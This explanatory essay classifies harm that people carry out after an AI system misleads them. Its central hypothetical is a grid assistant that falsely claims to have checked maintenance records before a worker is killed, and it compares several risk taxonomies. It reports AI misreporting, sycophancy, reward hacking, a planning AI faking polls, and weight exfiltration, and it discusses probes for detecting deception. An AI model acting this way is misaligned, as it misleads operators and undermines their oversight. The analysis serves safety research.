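# Misalignment, accident or misuse? Classifying harm that people carry out after an AI system misleads them

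## How a false statement by an AI system becomes harm done by a person

Some AI harm is human-mediated, meaning that a person believes a false statement from an AI system and causes harm by acting on it, often while trying to do their job well. Researchers, regulators and courts sort AI harm into types such as misuse, misalignment and accident, and the type affects who pays, which rules apply and what an engineer should fix. Human-mediated harm fits these types badly because they work best when there is a culprit, either a criminal using a capable tool or an AI system pursuing its own aim, and in these cases there may be neither.

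In a hypothetical example, a control room operator at a power grid wants to put a transmission line back into service. She first asks an AI assistant, which her company has connected to the maintenance records, whether the line is clear of crews. The assistant says that it checked the records and the line is clear, but it never opened them. The operator follows company procedure and energises the line, and a worker on it dies. Investigators later ask the assistant the same question several times. Sometimes it again claims to have checked, and sometimes it says it did not.

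The chief constable of West Midlands Police in England told Parliament that the use of Microsoft's Copilot assistant had introduced a football match that never took place into a report supporting a ban on visiting fans, according to PC Gamer's *UK police apologise to parliament*. In *Gavalas v. Google*, a wrongful-death suit described in The Indian Express' *Gavalas vs Gemini*, a father alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot drew his son into a delusion, sent him on violent missions and encouraged his suicide.

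### Output, belief, act, harm

The grid example is a chain of four links: an AI system's outputs mislead people, they become convinced of something false, they act on it, and damage results. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a catalogue of what can go wrong with general-purpose AI, covers the first three in its account of deceptive behaviour. The developer who builds the model, the deployer who puts it to use in a product or an organisation (here the grid company), and the user each have some control over the chain.

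1. **Output.** The developer's training shapes how readily the assistant claims a check that it has not made. The deployer decides whether the assistant can reach the maintenance record at all, and whether the software makes it open the record before it answers. The user controls only the wording of the question.
2. **Belief.** The operator does the believing, but the deployer chooses what she has to go on. A screen that lists the files the assistant opened would have shown her an empty list.
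3. **Act.** The operator energises the line. The deployer wrote the procedure that lets her do so on the strength of one answer.
4. **Harm.** An energised line kills only if nothing stands between it and the worker. A lock on the breaker to which the crew holds the key would have stopped the operator's act from reaching him. That is the deployer's equipment, and the developer has no say in it.

The operator performed the last act, but only the deployer contributed to all four links. Any one of three changes would have saved the worker: a forced lookup, a visible log or a lock. This counts against calling the death a structural risk, which means harm that arises from the interaction of several people, organisations or systems and that no single change to one of them would have prevented.

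None of the remaining labels fits well. Misuse requires a user who intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm, and the operator meant none. Overreliance, which is trusting an automated system more than its reliability warrants, seems closer, but she did what her employer told her to do. Misalignment means that a system causes harm for reasons, present in the system or its training, that its developers would not endorse. A trained habit of claiming that checks were done would qualify, but the investigators have found an assistant that answers one way and then the other, with no sign of a coherent goal, an aim that a system pursues consistently across contexts and over time. Accident, in the sense of unintended harm from a system's failure, covers almost everything that happened, but it is too broad to help predict whether the assistant will make the same claim again. *An Approach to Technical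 AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) groups AI risks partly by who had bad intent, which doesn't help much here because no person had any and nobody can tell whether the question makes sense for the assistant.

### Was it deception?

If the assistant deceived the operator, the case moves towards misalignment, and if it merely got something wrong, towards accident. This distinction is hard to apply because "deception" has no agreed definition. Authors start from a false belief in the listener and add a further condition, but they disagree about what that condition is.

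*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023), a survey of systems that have learned to mislead, defines deception as the "systematic inducement of false beliefs" in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This definition requires only a regular pattern of behaviour that tends to produce false beliefs and comes from optimising for something other than accuracy, so it applies whether or not a system literally has beliefs or goals. In one of the paper's examples, researchers at OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball, and human reviewers judged its attempts through a single camera. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the ball, which looked like a grasp. The reviewers' approval reinforced this behaviour, although the hand had never touched the ball and the system had no explicit awareness that a reviewer existed.

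The grid answer could have a similar origin. Someone rating replies can't tell from "I checked the record" whether a check took place. If raters rewarded such replies in training, the false claim reflects what raters approve of rather than what is true, which meets the second half of the definition.

The requirement that the system pursue an end other than truth is easy to meet, perhaps too easy. Park and colleagues count it as deceptive when a language model repeats a common misconception, such as the idea that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, because the model is optimised to predict how a text will continue and not to describe the world. By that reasoning almost any language model meets the requirement, so classifying a false statement as deception depends mostly on whether it is "systematic". Park and colleagues set aside confabulation, the fluent invention that unsuspecting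 users take for fact, and in an appendix they contrast systematic false beliefs with merely coincidental ones. An assistant that says it made a check on one occasion and denies it on the next can fail this test. Whether it fails depends on which statements are counted, because the definition gives no minimum rate, and an assistant that is inconsistent about this particular line might still claim hundreds of checks it never made across a year of similar questions.

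The other definition asks for intention. Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli proposed it in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), and Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, restate it. The setting is a causal model of a game: a diagram whose arrows show which variables influence which, in which every agent picks its decisions to maximise its utility, a number for how well things go for it. A speaker S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

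1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
2. T has a false belief about φ, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Belief and intention are defined here by behaviour. An agent believes φ if it acts as it would after observing that φ is true, and would have acted differently after observing that φ is false. It intends an outcome if it would not mind doing something else were that outcome guaranteed anyway.

A small war game from the same paper illustrates the definition. S is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only S knows which. S defends or retreats, and T sees the move and decides whether to attack, which it wants to do only if S is weak. S gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for the move that suits its type, which for a weak S is retreating. In equilibrium, T attacks only when S retreats, so a weak S defends and gets 2 points instead of the 1 it would get by retreating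 honestly. If T were certain not to attack, a weak S would get 3 points for retreating and still 2 for defending, so it would retreat. A weak S therefore defends in order to prevent the attack. T also falsely believes that S is strong, and S does not believe it, so all three conditions hold.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, give the test of intention in general form. Let π be the policy that the agent follows and π̂ one that it could have followed instead. The agent intentionally causes a set of outcomes Y, in a set of circumstances W, if

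$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum U\Big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\Big[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\Big]$$

and no smaller Y or W would satisfy the inequality. On the left is the utility the agent expects from what it does. On the right is the utility it would expect from the alternative if, in the circumstances W, something held the outcomes Y at the values that π would have given them. The demand for the smallest set keeps side effects out. In the paper's illustration, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. Had the money been coming anyway, Bob would have left the garage alone, so he intended to collect it. Had the car been doomed anyway, he would still have lit the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

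Applying this to the grid means choosing φ first, because the assistant made two false claims: that the line was clear, and that it had checked. The assistant acted as though it had observed a clear line, and would presumably have reported a crew if it had opened the record and found one listed. In the behavioural sense, it therefore believed the line was clear, so condition 3 fails for that claim and the assistant did not deceive anyone about the line. Condition 3 holds for the claim to have checked, at least on the occasion that mattered. The assistant made that claim even though nothing in the session showed an opened record, and a reply that does not vary with whether a check took place does not express a belief, in this sense, that one did.

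The answer then depends on condition 1, whether the assistant claimed that a check had been done in order to get the operator to go ahead. One could tell the assistant that she will energise the line whatever it replies, and see whether the false claim disappears. But this assistant sometimes drops the claim even when nothing has changed, so a single altered reply is no evidence. Many runs with and without the added sentence would show whether the claim becomes rarer, but even a clear difference in behaviour would not by itself prove intention. Ward and colleagues prove that behaviour and intention match for an agent that switches policy only for a strict gain and is "robustly optimal", meaning that it maximises its expected utility under every change to its environment. They argue that GPT-4, the OpenAI model they tested, is close enough to such an agent.

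Some of the paper's results look sensible. GPT-4 told a user with a suspected heart attack to call for emergency help and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it advised him to chew an aspirin. By the test, GPT-4 had intended to get him an ambulance. Another result shows how the method can give a wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused the same request when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The paper notes that, read naively, this change implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. More likely, the extra sentence made the request look dangerous.

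The inequality also makes intention hard to judge when an assistant sometimes gives a false reply and sometimes an honest one. If the two replies are worth exactly the same to the assistant, the inequality holds without fixing any outcome, so the smallest Y is empty and the assistant intended nothing by choosing the false reply over the honest one. If the false reply is worth more, and the honest one sometimes appears because language models pick their words partly at random, the assistant may well have had an intention. Investigators could collect identical transcripts in both cases, so with the evidence in the grid example, the causal definition does not settle whether the assistant had an intention.

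Other papers define deception differently. *AI Deception* (2025), a later survey with the same main title as the one by Park and his co-authors, refers to false beliefs that secure "self-beneficial outcomes", and it is hard to say what the grid assistant gained. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* requires only that the outputs reliably mislead, and it lists an inaccurate learned picture of the world among the causes, so a system that was wrong every time purely out of ignorance would count as deceptive. An incident report that calls an answer "deceptive" therefore gives readers little information unless it states which definition it uses.

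### A warning about mental language

In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) urge caution with words such as "scheming", which means the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals. Writing from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, they compare research on AI scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. Trainers believed their apes were signing sentences until the psychologist Herb Terrace reviewed recordings and found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Summerfield and colleagues do not claim that scheming is impossible, but they ask researchers to rule out more ordinary explanations first. For reports of deceptive models, the more ordinary explanation is that models are prone to inadvertent factual errors.

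Summerfield and colleagues set a stricter condition for deception than the causal definition does. The system must mislead while privately maintaining an accurate representation of the truth, and they advise caution with mental terms where no experiment can establish both. A bluffer who has no idea of the facts meets the causal definition, which requires only that the speaker not believe what it conveys, but fails this stricter condition. The grid assistant had no accurate representation of the line because it never opened the record. It may have accurately represented its own failure to look, but the transcript alone cannot show that. Summerfield and colleagues compare the problem to judging a tennis player who calls a good serve out. Only a record of many calls can show whether the player cheats or misjudged the ball.

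Park and colleagues had already answered an earlier form of this objection. They wrote that debates over definitions give little comfort if a system's behaviour spreads false beliefs across society, and that a model that only plays roles can still play a deceptive one. That is a fair point about prevention, because the grid company needs to stop false claims of checking whatever causes them. The objection applies more strongly to how people would retell the story, in which the assistant lied to the operator and later admitted it. "Admitted" implies that the assistant knew all along, but the same model could have produced the later reply without any trace of what happened in the control room. Until someone has shown deception under a stated definition, "misleading output" is the safer term for the grid answer, because it means only an output that gives a person a false belief, whatever produced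 the output.

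## The existing categories and the question each one asks

Calling the grid assistant's answer a misleading output doesn't settle what kind of harm it led to, and there are many schemes for classifying that harm. In *The AI Risk Repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024) collected 74 documents that classify AI risks and extracted 1,725 risks from them, partly because writers use one word for different problems and different words for the same problem. Two investigators who agree on every fact of the grid death could still classify it differently, because one sorts by whether anybody meant harm and the other by what information the system had, or by how widely people use the technology.

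### Accident, misuse and the steps before the last one

*Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) describes dividing AI risks into misuse and accidents as the prevailing approach of the time. Misuse covers unethical uses of AI, most clearly malicious ones such as making a fake video to disrupt politics. Accidents cover harm from AI systems that behave in unintended ways, and the standard example is a self-driving car that misunderstands its surroundings and crashes. Classifying a case this way means asking whether a person put the system to a bad use or the system did something that nobody wanted.

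That question makes the grid death an accident, since no one wanted an assistant that reports checks it has not made, but the category fits imperfectly. Zwetsloot and Dafoe complain that both classes draw attention only to the last step of a causal chain, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that misbehaved. The last step in the grid case was the operator energising the line, which was neither misuse nor unintended behaviour by a machine. An investigator who writes "accident" therefore has to skip over her and classify the assistant's answer instead. Misuse is also hard to rule out, because the word "unethical" doesn't require malice. Someone who thinks it wrong to let staff energise a line on a chatbot's word could call the company's procedure misuse.

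The narrow focus matters to Zwetsloot and Dafoe because it affects which remedies analysts consider. Analysts who see misuse look to a malicious individual's motives or access, while those who see an accident look for a more careful or competent engineer. Both assume that changing one agent would have made the harm much less likely. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add a structural perspective for situations where it would not, because the technology has altered everyone's incentives. One of their examples is the European railway system before the First World War, which worked as designed and which nobody misused. The timetables interlocked, so states had to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all. On one prominent reading, which historians still debate, this contributed to a war that grew largely out of defensive decisions.

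The surroundings can also put pressure on the system. In early 2018 one of Uber's self-driving cars killed someone, and commentators at first blamed its vision software. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. But engineers had turned off the emergency brake because they feared an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive, who was reportedly considering cutting the self-driving unit.

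Zwetsloot and Dafoe still count the Uber crash as an accident, and they use "structural" for a second way of describing the same event. Shah and colleagues at Google DeepMind later made structural harm a separate category, reserved for harm that changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have prevented. The Uber crash would probably fall outside this category, since leaving the brake on might have been enough to prevent it. The grid death also falls outside it, because a lock on the breaker would have saved the worker. But one can still ask, in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's 2019 sense of "structural", what made the company content with a single answer from an assistant.

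### Where negligence goes

The original pair of terms, "accident" and "misuse", has no obvious place for people who see a danger and go ahead anyway. Krueger (2023) makes this complaint in *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy*, a LessWrong post about existential risk ("x-risk"), by which he means AI that kills everyone. He argues that "accident" suggests an unpredictable effect, when the risk was "painfully obvious" and developers did not take it seriously enough. In his view, the word absolves people who should have known better, some of whom almost certainly did. He objects to "misuse" because it suggests a villain who intended the outcome, and almost nobody wants to destroy the world.

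Krueger expects something in between. He thinks most people are somewhat selfish and will accept a little risk to everyone for a large benefit to themselves. Unless regulation stops them, they will deploy a technology without properly accounting for the harm to others. He objects less to either word than to presenting the two as the only possibilities.

Most of the replies were about what "accident" means. John Wentworth said he associates the word with what Krueger described, a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, because industrial accidents usually happen that way. Rohin Shah, who two years later was first author on the Google DeepMind paper, pointed out that people call the Boeing 737 MAX crashes accidents and still blame Boeing for them. He thought "structural" was the word that excuses people, since it suggests that no specific person or organisation was at fault, though he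 agreed that "accident" can sound blameless where nobody is deploying a product. Steven Byrnes cited the American presidential commission on the accident at Three Mile Island, which had "accident" in its name and assigned plenty of blame.

The word "accident" has different connotations in other fields. Olivier Coutu reported that people in road safety are giving it up because it implies that the driver didn't see the crash coming and doesn't deserve blame for it. Erich Grunewald replied that in aviation it means roughly any unplanned and undesired loss, and that engineers there take the risk of accidents very seriously.

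Krueger called Shah's argument a good point but still worried that if people stop talking about structure, they will conclude that developers just need to be more careful, and will overlook the incentives that push developers towards less caution. Evan Murphy suggested replacing "accident" with "gross negligence" or "recklessness". Rob Bensinger objected that a researcher who heard about "recklessness risk" would find no reckless feelings in themselves and decide that the warning was meant for someone else. He also thought the new words would shift attention from the properties of the AI system to the psychology of its developers.

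Byrnes also defended the distinction on the grounds that newcomers need it. In his experience, people hear about AI catastrophes and assume that somebody must want one, even after he has told them many times that he means the kind nobody wants. Krueger answered that "unintentional" would probably be a better term than "accident" in most cases, and that a known side effect is not an accident.

The replies are persuasive about the meaning of "accident". People do blame companies for accidents, and if the word sounds innocent on the roads but not in aviation, its connotation seems to depend on who is listening. But the replies don't answer the objection to the dichotomy. Sorting harms into two classes by whether anyone wanted them leaves no place to record the separate question of whether anyone should have foreseen them. Seb Farquhar made a similar point in the thread when he read Krueger as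 describing events that are negligent but unintended, which would sit between the two classes.

The grid company case is a small example of such an event. Nobody there wanted a death, but the procedure accepted one unverified answer as proof that a line was clear, which looks negligent even if nothing goes wrong. An investigator who writes "accident" records that the death was unintended but leaves out the procedure.

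### Bad intent, human or artificial

Shah and colleagues wanted groups of risks that call for similar safeguards, so they sorted by features such as which actor, if any, has bad intent. They arrived at four areas:

- **Misuse:** the user intentionally uses the AI system to cause harm, against the intent of the developer.
- **Misalignment:** the AI system knowingly causes harm against the intent of the developer.
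- **Mistakes:** the AI system's outputs cause harm, but the system did not know that they would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend.
- **Structural risks:** the harm comes from the dynamics among several people, organisations or AI systems, and no single change of the kinds described above would have prevented it.

A diagram in the paper describes misuse as a case where the user is the adversary and misalignment as one where the AI is the adversary. It attributes the risk from mistakes to the complexity of the real world, and structural risks to factors such as incentives and culture.

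However, the definitions separate misalignment from mistakes by what the system knew, so bad intent is a poor guide to the border. The paper uses "know" broadly, to include whatever one could in principle predict from the system and its training. A lending model that has picked up a bias against a minority group and rejects its members' applications counts as misaligned, though few people would call it an adversary. In the grid, someone using the diagram would rule out misalignment because the assistant shows no sign of a coherent goal, while someone using the definition would still consider it, because a trained habit of claiming to have run checks could be enough.

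A second difficulty is that the paper defines mistakes twice, and human-mediated harm fits one definition much better than the other. The extended abstract defines a mistake as a short sequence of outputs that "directly cause harm". Its example also involves a power grid. An AI agent running the grid has no information that a transmission line needs maintenance, so it overloads the line and burns it out, and the power fails. That agent controls the equipment, whereas the assistant in the control room only answers questions. The assistant's answer leads to the worker's death only because somebody else believes it and operates a switch, so on a strict reading of "directly" the answer is not a mistake.

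The definition in the body of the paper does not include the word "directly". It classifies a harmful output as a mistake if the system did not know that the output would lead to harmful consequences that the developer did not intend. The present-day example is an AI system that failed to recognise sarcasm and seriously suggested adding glue to get cheese to stick to pizza. This advice causes harm only if somebody reads it, believes it, puts the glue on the pizza and eats it, which is the same chain of output, belief, act and harm as in the control room.

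The version in the body fits the rest of the paper better. In one of the paper's misalignment scenarios, an AI system that helps to plan a city aims to give every neighbourhood the same layout. It persuades the planners to adopt the design, fabricates polls that show popular support and hides negative feedback. Any harm to the residents would come through the planners' actions, yet Shah and colleagues still count it as misalignment. If "directly" excluded human-mediated harm from mistakes, a planning system that deliberately faked a poll would be misaligned, but one that unknowingly produced the same false poll would fit none of the categories.

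The word "directly" may also have a more modest purpose. Shah and colleagues require the sequence of outputs to be short so that one can treat the surroundings as roughly constant while the system produces it, which separates mistakes from structural risks that build up over a long time. They don't explain "directly", but if it serves the same purpose, an answer that an operator acts on at once is direct enough.

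The paper gives little support for classifying a case on the basis of one adverb. Shah and colleagues write that the four areas are not a categorisation, since they are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive, and that many concrete cases will be mixtures. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it smuggle out its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. They also set mistakes aside because their subject is severe harm to humanity, which they think mistakes are much less likely to cause than misuse or misalignment. They therefore had less reason to refine their definition of mistakes.

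A gap between the areas therefore doesn't make the paper contradictory, but it becomes a problem when someone uses the four labels on an incident form that requires exactly one answer for every case. The grid death could be classified as misalignment or as a mistake, depending on whether the false claim that a check had been done came from something in the assistant or its training.

### One kind of false answer in three chapters

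*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence on general-purpose AI, uses three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. A summary on the legal blog Inside Privacy, *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, describes malicious use as someone intentionally using AI to cause harm, and malfunctions as AI systems failing or operating outside intended parameters. The report defines systemic risks in a footnote as those that result from widespread deployment of highly capable general-purpose AI across society and the economy. It cautions that the EU's AI Act uses the same term differently, to mean risks of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.

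Malicious use depends on a person's intention, malfunction on how a system performed, and systemic risk on how widely people have adopted the technology. One event can therefore fit all three categories.

The grid death looks at first like a plain malfunction. The executive summary lists fabricated information and misleading advice among the reliability problems of current systems. An Australian government summary, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *International AI safety report 2026*, gives misleading information as its one example of how AI systems malfunction. AI systems that hallucinate, or invent facts, have cited legal precedents that do not exist and reduced fares for bereaved passengers that no airline offered. Bengio and colleagues also cite a study in which models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions they were asked. Most of the harm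 in such cases occurs only if a lawyer, a traveller or a doctor acts on the answer, but Bengio and colleagues still classify the cases as malfunctions.

They do think the person in the chain affects how dangerous a malfunction is. They consider AI agents riskier than systems that only produce text or images for humans to review, because an agent can cause harm before anyone can intervene. On this view, the human between the output and the harm is a safeguard. The grid operator could review only the answer itself, and she also did the damage herself.

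False beliefs appear in the other two categories as well. Manipulation, which means influencing a person towards a goal without their full awareness or understanding, falls under malicious use. Bengio and colleagues list a sabotage experiment with 108 participants that used realistic scenarios and 40,000-word documents. After half an hour, the AI had raised the participants' error rate by 40 percentage points. People who err because an AI system misled them are in the same position as the operator, except that their error was caused deliberately.

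But the same pages also cover unintended effects. Bengio and colleagues write that AI products optimised for engagement, such as some companion chatbots, can reinforce harmful beliefs or encourage users to take dangerous actions. They report that some users took their own lives after extended interactions with chatbots, and that investigations are continuing. They say that most of this material is about misuse but much of the evidence also applies to other risks. A reader going by the heading would still look for a malicious user, but in a case like *Gavalas v. Google* the user is the person who died.

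Bengio and colleagues return to suicide and psychosis during chatbot use in their pages on human autonomy, under systemic risks, this time as possible effects on people's mental health. The same pages cover automation bias, the tendency to trust a system's output without sufficient scrutiny. In a randomised experiment, 2,784 people annotated data with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct its errors when a correction took extra effort, or when they had a more favourable attitude to AI. Bengio and colleagues add that hallucinations and sycophantic answers, which reflect what a user already thinks at the expense of accuracy, can impair people's ability to make informed decisions.

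The classification of a false answer therefore depends on which part of the incident an analyst is studying. Research into why the assistant claimed that a check had been made would come under malfunctions, and research into why operators believe such claims would come under systemic risks. If an attacker had planted the claim to get a worker killed, the case would be malicious use, even though the answer could have been worded identically.

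The malfunction category also puts ordinary unreliability and loss of control under one label. Loss of control includes the possibility that a misaligned system gives false information so that it can keep pursuing its goal. In discussing misalignment, Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which AI systems that received feedback on their answers became more persuasive to the people judging them, but no more accurate. Something similar may have happened to the grid assistant in training. An investigator can write "malfunction" without finding out whether it did, so the label is easy to apply but not much help in predicting what the assistant will do next.

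### Human, AI or "other"

Slattery and colleagues sort every risk twice, by its cause and by the kind of hazard or harm. Their first scheme, the Causal Taxonomy, has three variables:

- **Entity:** a decision or action by humans caused the risk, or one by an AI system did, or the value is "other", which covers interaction between humans and AI as well as causes that are ambiguous or unspecified.
- **Intent:** the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, an unexpected one, or the source does not make clear which.
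- **Timing:** the risk occurs before deployment, after it, or across both phases, with unspecified cases in the last group.

The grid death is unintentional and comes after deployment. "Intentional" has an unusual meaning here, since an outcome qualifies if someone merely expected it while pursuing a goal. If a company expected its procedure to kill a worker now and then, and kept it because it saved time, those deaths would count as intentional even if the company regretted every one. The variable thus captures part of what Krueger found missing from accident and misuse, but not carelessness in which nobody expected the harm.

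Entity is the difficult variable to code. The operator caused the death by acting on a belief that came from the assistant's answer, so "other" is the natural value. This class fits harm arising between one person and one AI system more closely than any class in the other schemes discussed here, but it also holds every risk whose source was vague about the cause. Slattery and colleagues coded 21% of risks as "other", 42% as caused by AI systems and 38% as caused by humans. It is unclear how much of the 21% reflects interaction and how much reflects poor description. They acknowledge that many risks emerge from interactions between humans and AI, and that the taxonomies they reviewed rarely theorised such interactions explicitly.

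Their second scheme, the Domain Taxonomy, has 24 subdomains, and a risk may span several. Four are plausible for the grid.

*False or misleading information* covers systems that inadvertently produce incorrect or deceptive information and so give users inaccurate beliefs. That describes the assistant's answer well. However, the description also mentions harm to people who make decisions based on false beliefs, and in the control room the person who made the decision was unhurt, while the victim was a worker who may never have heard of the assistant.

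*Overreliance and unsafe use* includes harm from inappropriate use of AI in critical situations. The category fits if one regards the company's procedure as inappropriate, but less well if one looks only at the operator, who followed that procedure.

*AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values* can apply even to an assistant without a coherent goal, because the category's description is broader than its title. It includes misaligned behaviour that humans introduce during development, for instance through reward hacking, in which a system learns to score well in training without doing what its developers wanted. A habit of claiming to have checked things would qualify if raters had rewarded it. The alternative explanation is *lack of capability or robustness*, which covers systems that fail to perform reliably under varying conditions.

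A careful coder could tick all four categories, but someone in a hurry might tick only the one that matches the first line of the incident report. Slattery and colleagues have not tested whether independent users assign new risks to the same classes. They also built both schemes to code short descriptions of risks in other people's documents, so the categories were not designed for incidents with transcripts and witnesses.

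### The grid death under each scheme

None of the schemes requires an investigator to call the grid death misuse, and most allow it to be classified as some kind of failure. They differ mainly in what an investigator must find out before choosing a label. An investigator using Zwetsloot and Dafoe's scheme needs to know only that nobody wanted the assistant to behave as it did. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, the investigator cannot choose a label until someone has explained why the assistant claimed that a check had been done.

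| Scheme | Classes | Sorting question | The grid death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Misuse and accident, with structure as an added perspective | Did a person use the system badly, or did the system behave in a way nobody intended? What pressures lay behind it? | Accident, with a further question about why the company relied on one answer |
| Shah and colleagues | Misuse, misalignment, mistakes, structural risks | Which actor, if any, had bad intent? In practice, also what the system knew | Misalignment or mistake, depending on the source of the false claim |
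| Bengio and colleagues | Malicious use, malfunctions, systemic risks | Did someone intend harm, did the system fail, or did the harm come from widespread use? | Malfunction, with the operator's trust in the answer under systemic risks |
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Entity, intent, timing | Who or what caused the risk, was the outcome expected, and when did it occur? | Other, unintentional, post-deployment |
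| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | 24 overlapping subdomains | What kind of hazard or harm is it? | False or misleading information, possibly overreliance, and either AI pursuing its own goals or lack of capability |

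## Did the system know? Telling misalignment from accident

In Shah and colleagues' scheme, the grid death was misalignment if the assistant knew that its answer would cause harm, and a mistake if it did not. They treat whether the assistant knew as a question about causes rather than about a mind, which investigators could in principle answer from logs, training data and the model's internal activity.

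### The intrinsic-reason test

By their definition, a system is misaligned if its outputs cause harm for intrinsic reasons that its designers would not endorse. An intrinsic reason is a factor the system could in principle predict, so the factor must be present in the system or its training process. An extrinsic reason is a fact about the outside world that nobody gave the system. Harm that occurs for an extrinsic reason is generally a mistake.

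In their example of an extrinsic reason, an assistant tells a joke about death that would normally be funny, but the user is at a funeral and has not told the assistant. Someone who examined the whole assistant and all of its training would find no sign that this joke would hurt. In the biased lending model, however, they might find a part that changes its evaluation according to the applicant's protected status, which the designers would not endorse.

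An investigator has to identify the factor that made the output harmful and work out whether it was inside or outside the system. If it was inside, the investigator must also ask whether the designers would endorse it. Factors inside the system include wrong inputs to training, such as bad data or a reward for the wrong behaviour, and "flawed cognition", meaning beliefs or internal goals that went wrong for other reasons. Shah and colleagues admit that wrong inputs and flawed cognition may be hard to separate.

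It is enough that someone could train a probe to predict the factor, even if the model can't put it into words. A probe is a small classifier that uses a model's activations, the numbers the model computes while producing an answer, to estimate whether some property holds. Shah and colleagues compare such factors to unconscious biases, which influence what people do even though people can't describe them.

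This test does not require the system to have a coherent goal. Shah and colleagues list sycophancy among their examples of misalignment with a short-horizon goal. In an experiment they cite, a user asked a model to comment on an argument and mentioned liking or disliking it, and the model's evaluation agreed with the user 80% of the time. This may be because raters preferred replies that matched their own views, or because part of the model infers the user's feelings and adjusts the evaluation to suit. Neither explanation involves a plan that extends beyond the reply. But if an engineer asks such a model about a weak design, is told that it is excellent and builds it, the resulting harm is human-mediated and caused by misalignment.

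The city-planning system that fabricates polls to win over officials has a long-horizon goal, which it pursues although it is aware that most people would dislike its plan. If the polls failed to convince the officials, it might try something else. A sycophantic assistant has no goal that depends on whether anyone builds the design. Shah and colleagues consider misalignment easier to identify and address when the system has no long-horizon goal, and they expect severe harm mainly when it has one. In their scheme, though, the lack of such a goal does not make the harm an accident.

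### Three versions of the grid death

Suppose the assistant did open the maintenance record and it showed a clear line, but a crew had gone out since the last update. The assistant accurately reported what it found, and the harm came from a fact that nobody had entered. Shah and colleagues would call this a mistake, and "accident" is the right word for it. That classification would be less certain if a date on the record showed how old it was, because the assistant would then have had a reason for doubt and failed to pass it on.

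Now suppose the assistant never opened the record, and a probe detects "no lookup" in its activations at the moment it claims to have checked. This is misalignment, because the system contained the fact that made its claim false, and its designers would not endorse making the claim anyway. It would also meet Summerfield and colleagues' strict condition for deception, though only for the claim to have checked. However, a probe can show that information is present but not whether it affects the answer. Investigators would also have to alter the internal representation and see whether the answer changed. If it did not, they would have to look for another cause of the false claim.

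In another version, probes find nothing because the assistant has no internal trace of whether it looked. During training, however, raters rewarded confident reports of completed work, whether or not the reports were true. This is also misalignment, because the reward was a wrong input to training and the false claim is predictable from it. The evidence would be in the developer's training records, which the grid company may never see.

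A system can still be misaligned if it is sincere. Shah and colleagues describe a scenario in which training rewards a stock-trading system for making money and penalises it only when it is caught insider trading. The system might come to "honestly believe" that its conduct is legitimate, perhaps by forgetting the fraud. They count this as misalignment because training selected for the false belief.

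These verdicts depend on which cause of the death counts as the reason for it. The worker died because the assistant claimed to have checked, but also because he was on the line, which was a fact about the outside world, like the funeral. The test has no explicit rule for choosing between these causes. One reasonable approach is to ask what the assistant would have needed to avoid the harmful reply. It would have needed to know about the funeral to hold back the joke, but it could have avoided the claim that it had checked without knowing anything about the crew, just by reporting accurately what it had done in its own session. On this approach, the reason for the worker's death was inside the system.

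The same approach gives a different answer if the record the assistant skipped was out of date. If the assistant had admitted skipping it, the operator would have opened the record herself, seen the line listed as clear and energised the line. The false claim would still be a defect that the developer should fix, but it would not be the reason the worker died.

### Finding out what a model knew

These versions are easy to tell apart because the description states what was going on inside the assistant. Investigators of a real case would have to find that out, and the closest research is on hallucinations. A model can give a wrong answer because it doesn't know the right one, or despite knowing it. Simhi and colleagues (2024), in *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations*, developed a way to separate the two. They identified facts that a model knew, asked about them in settings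 designed to induce errors, and kept the cases in which the model answered wrongly. They used greedy decoding, in which a model always picks its most probable next word, so random sampling could not explain the errors.

Simhi and colleagues tested three models in four such settings and examined only the two extremes of knowledge. Many practical cases may lie in between. *Constructing Benchmarks and Interventions for Combating Hallucinations in LLMs* (2024) has a middle category for questions where the model treats the right answer as one of several candidates, with no clear preference among them. It is hard to say whether a model in that state "knew" the answer.

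An investigator can't conclude that a model lacked the correct information just because it gave a false answer with high certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) describes models that answer a question correctly but then, after a subtle change to the prompt that resembles ordinary use, give a wrong answer with high certainty.

*What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) counts a model as erring despite knowledge if it can correctly answer the same question, or an equivalent one, without further training. The paper compares such errors to the mistake people make on a trick question. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, people readily answer "two", although they know that Noah built the ark.

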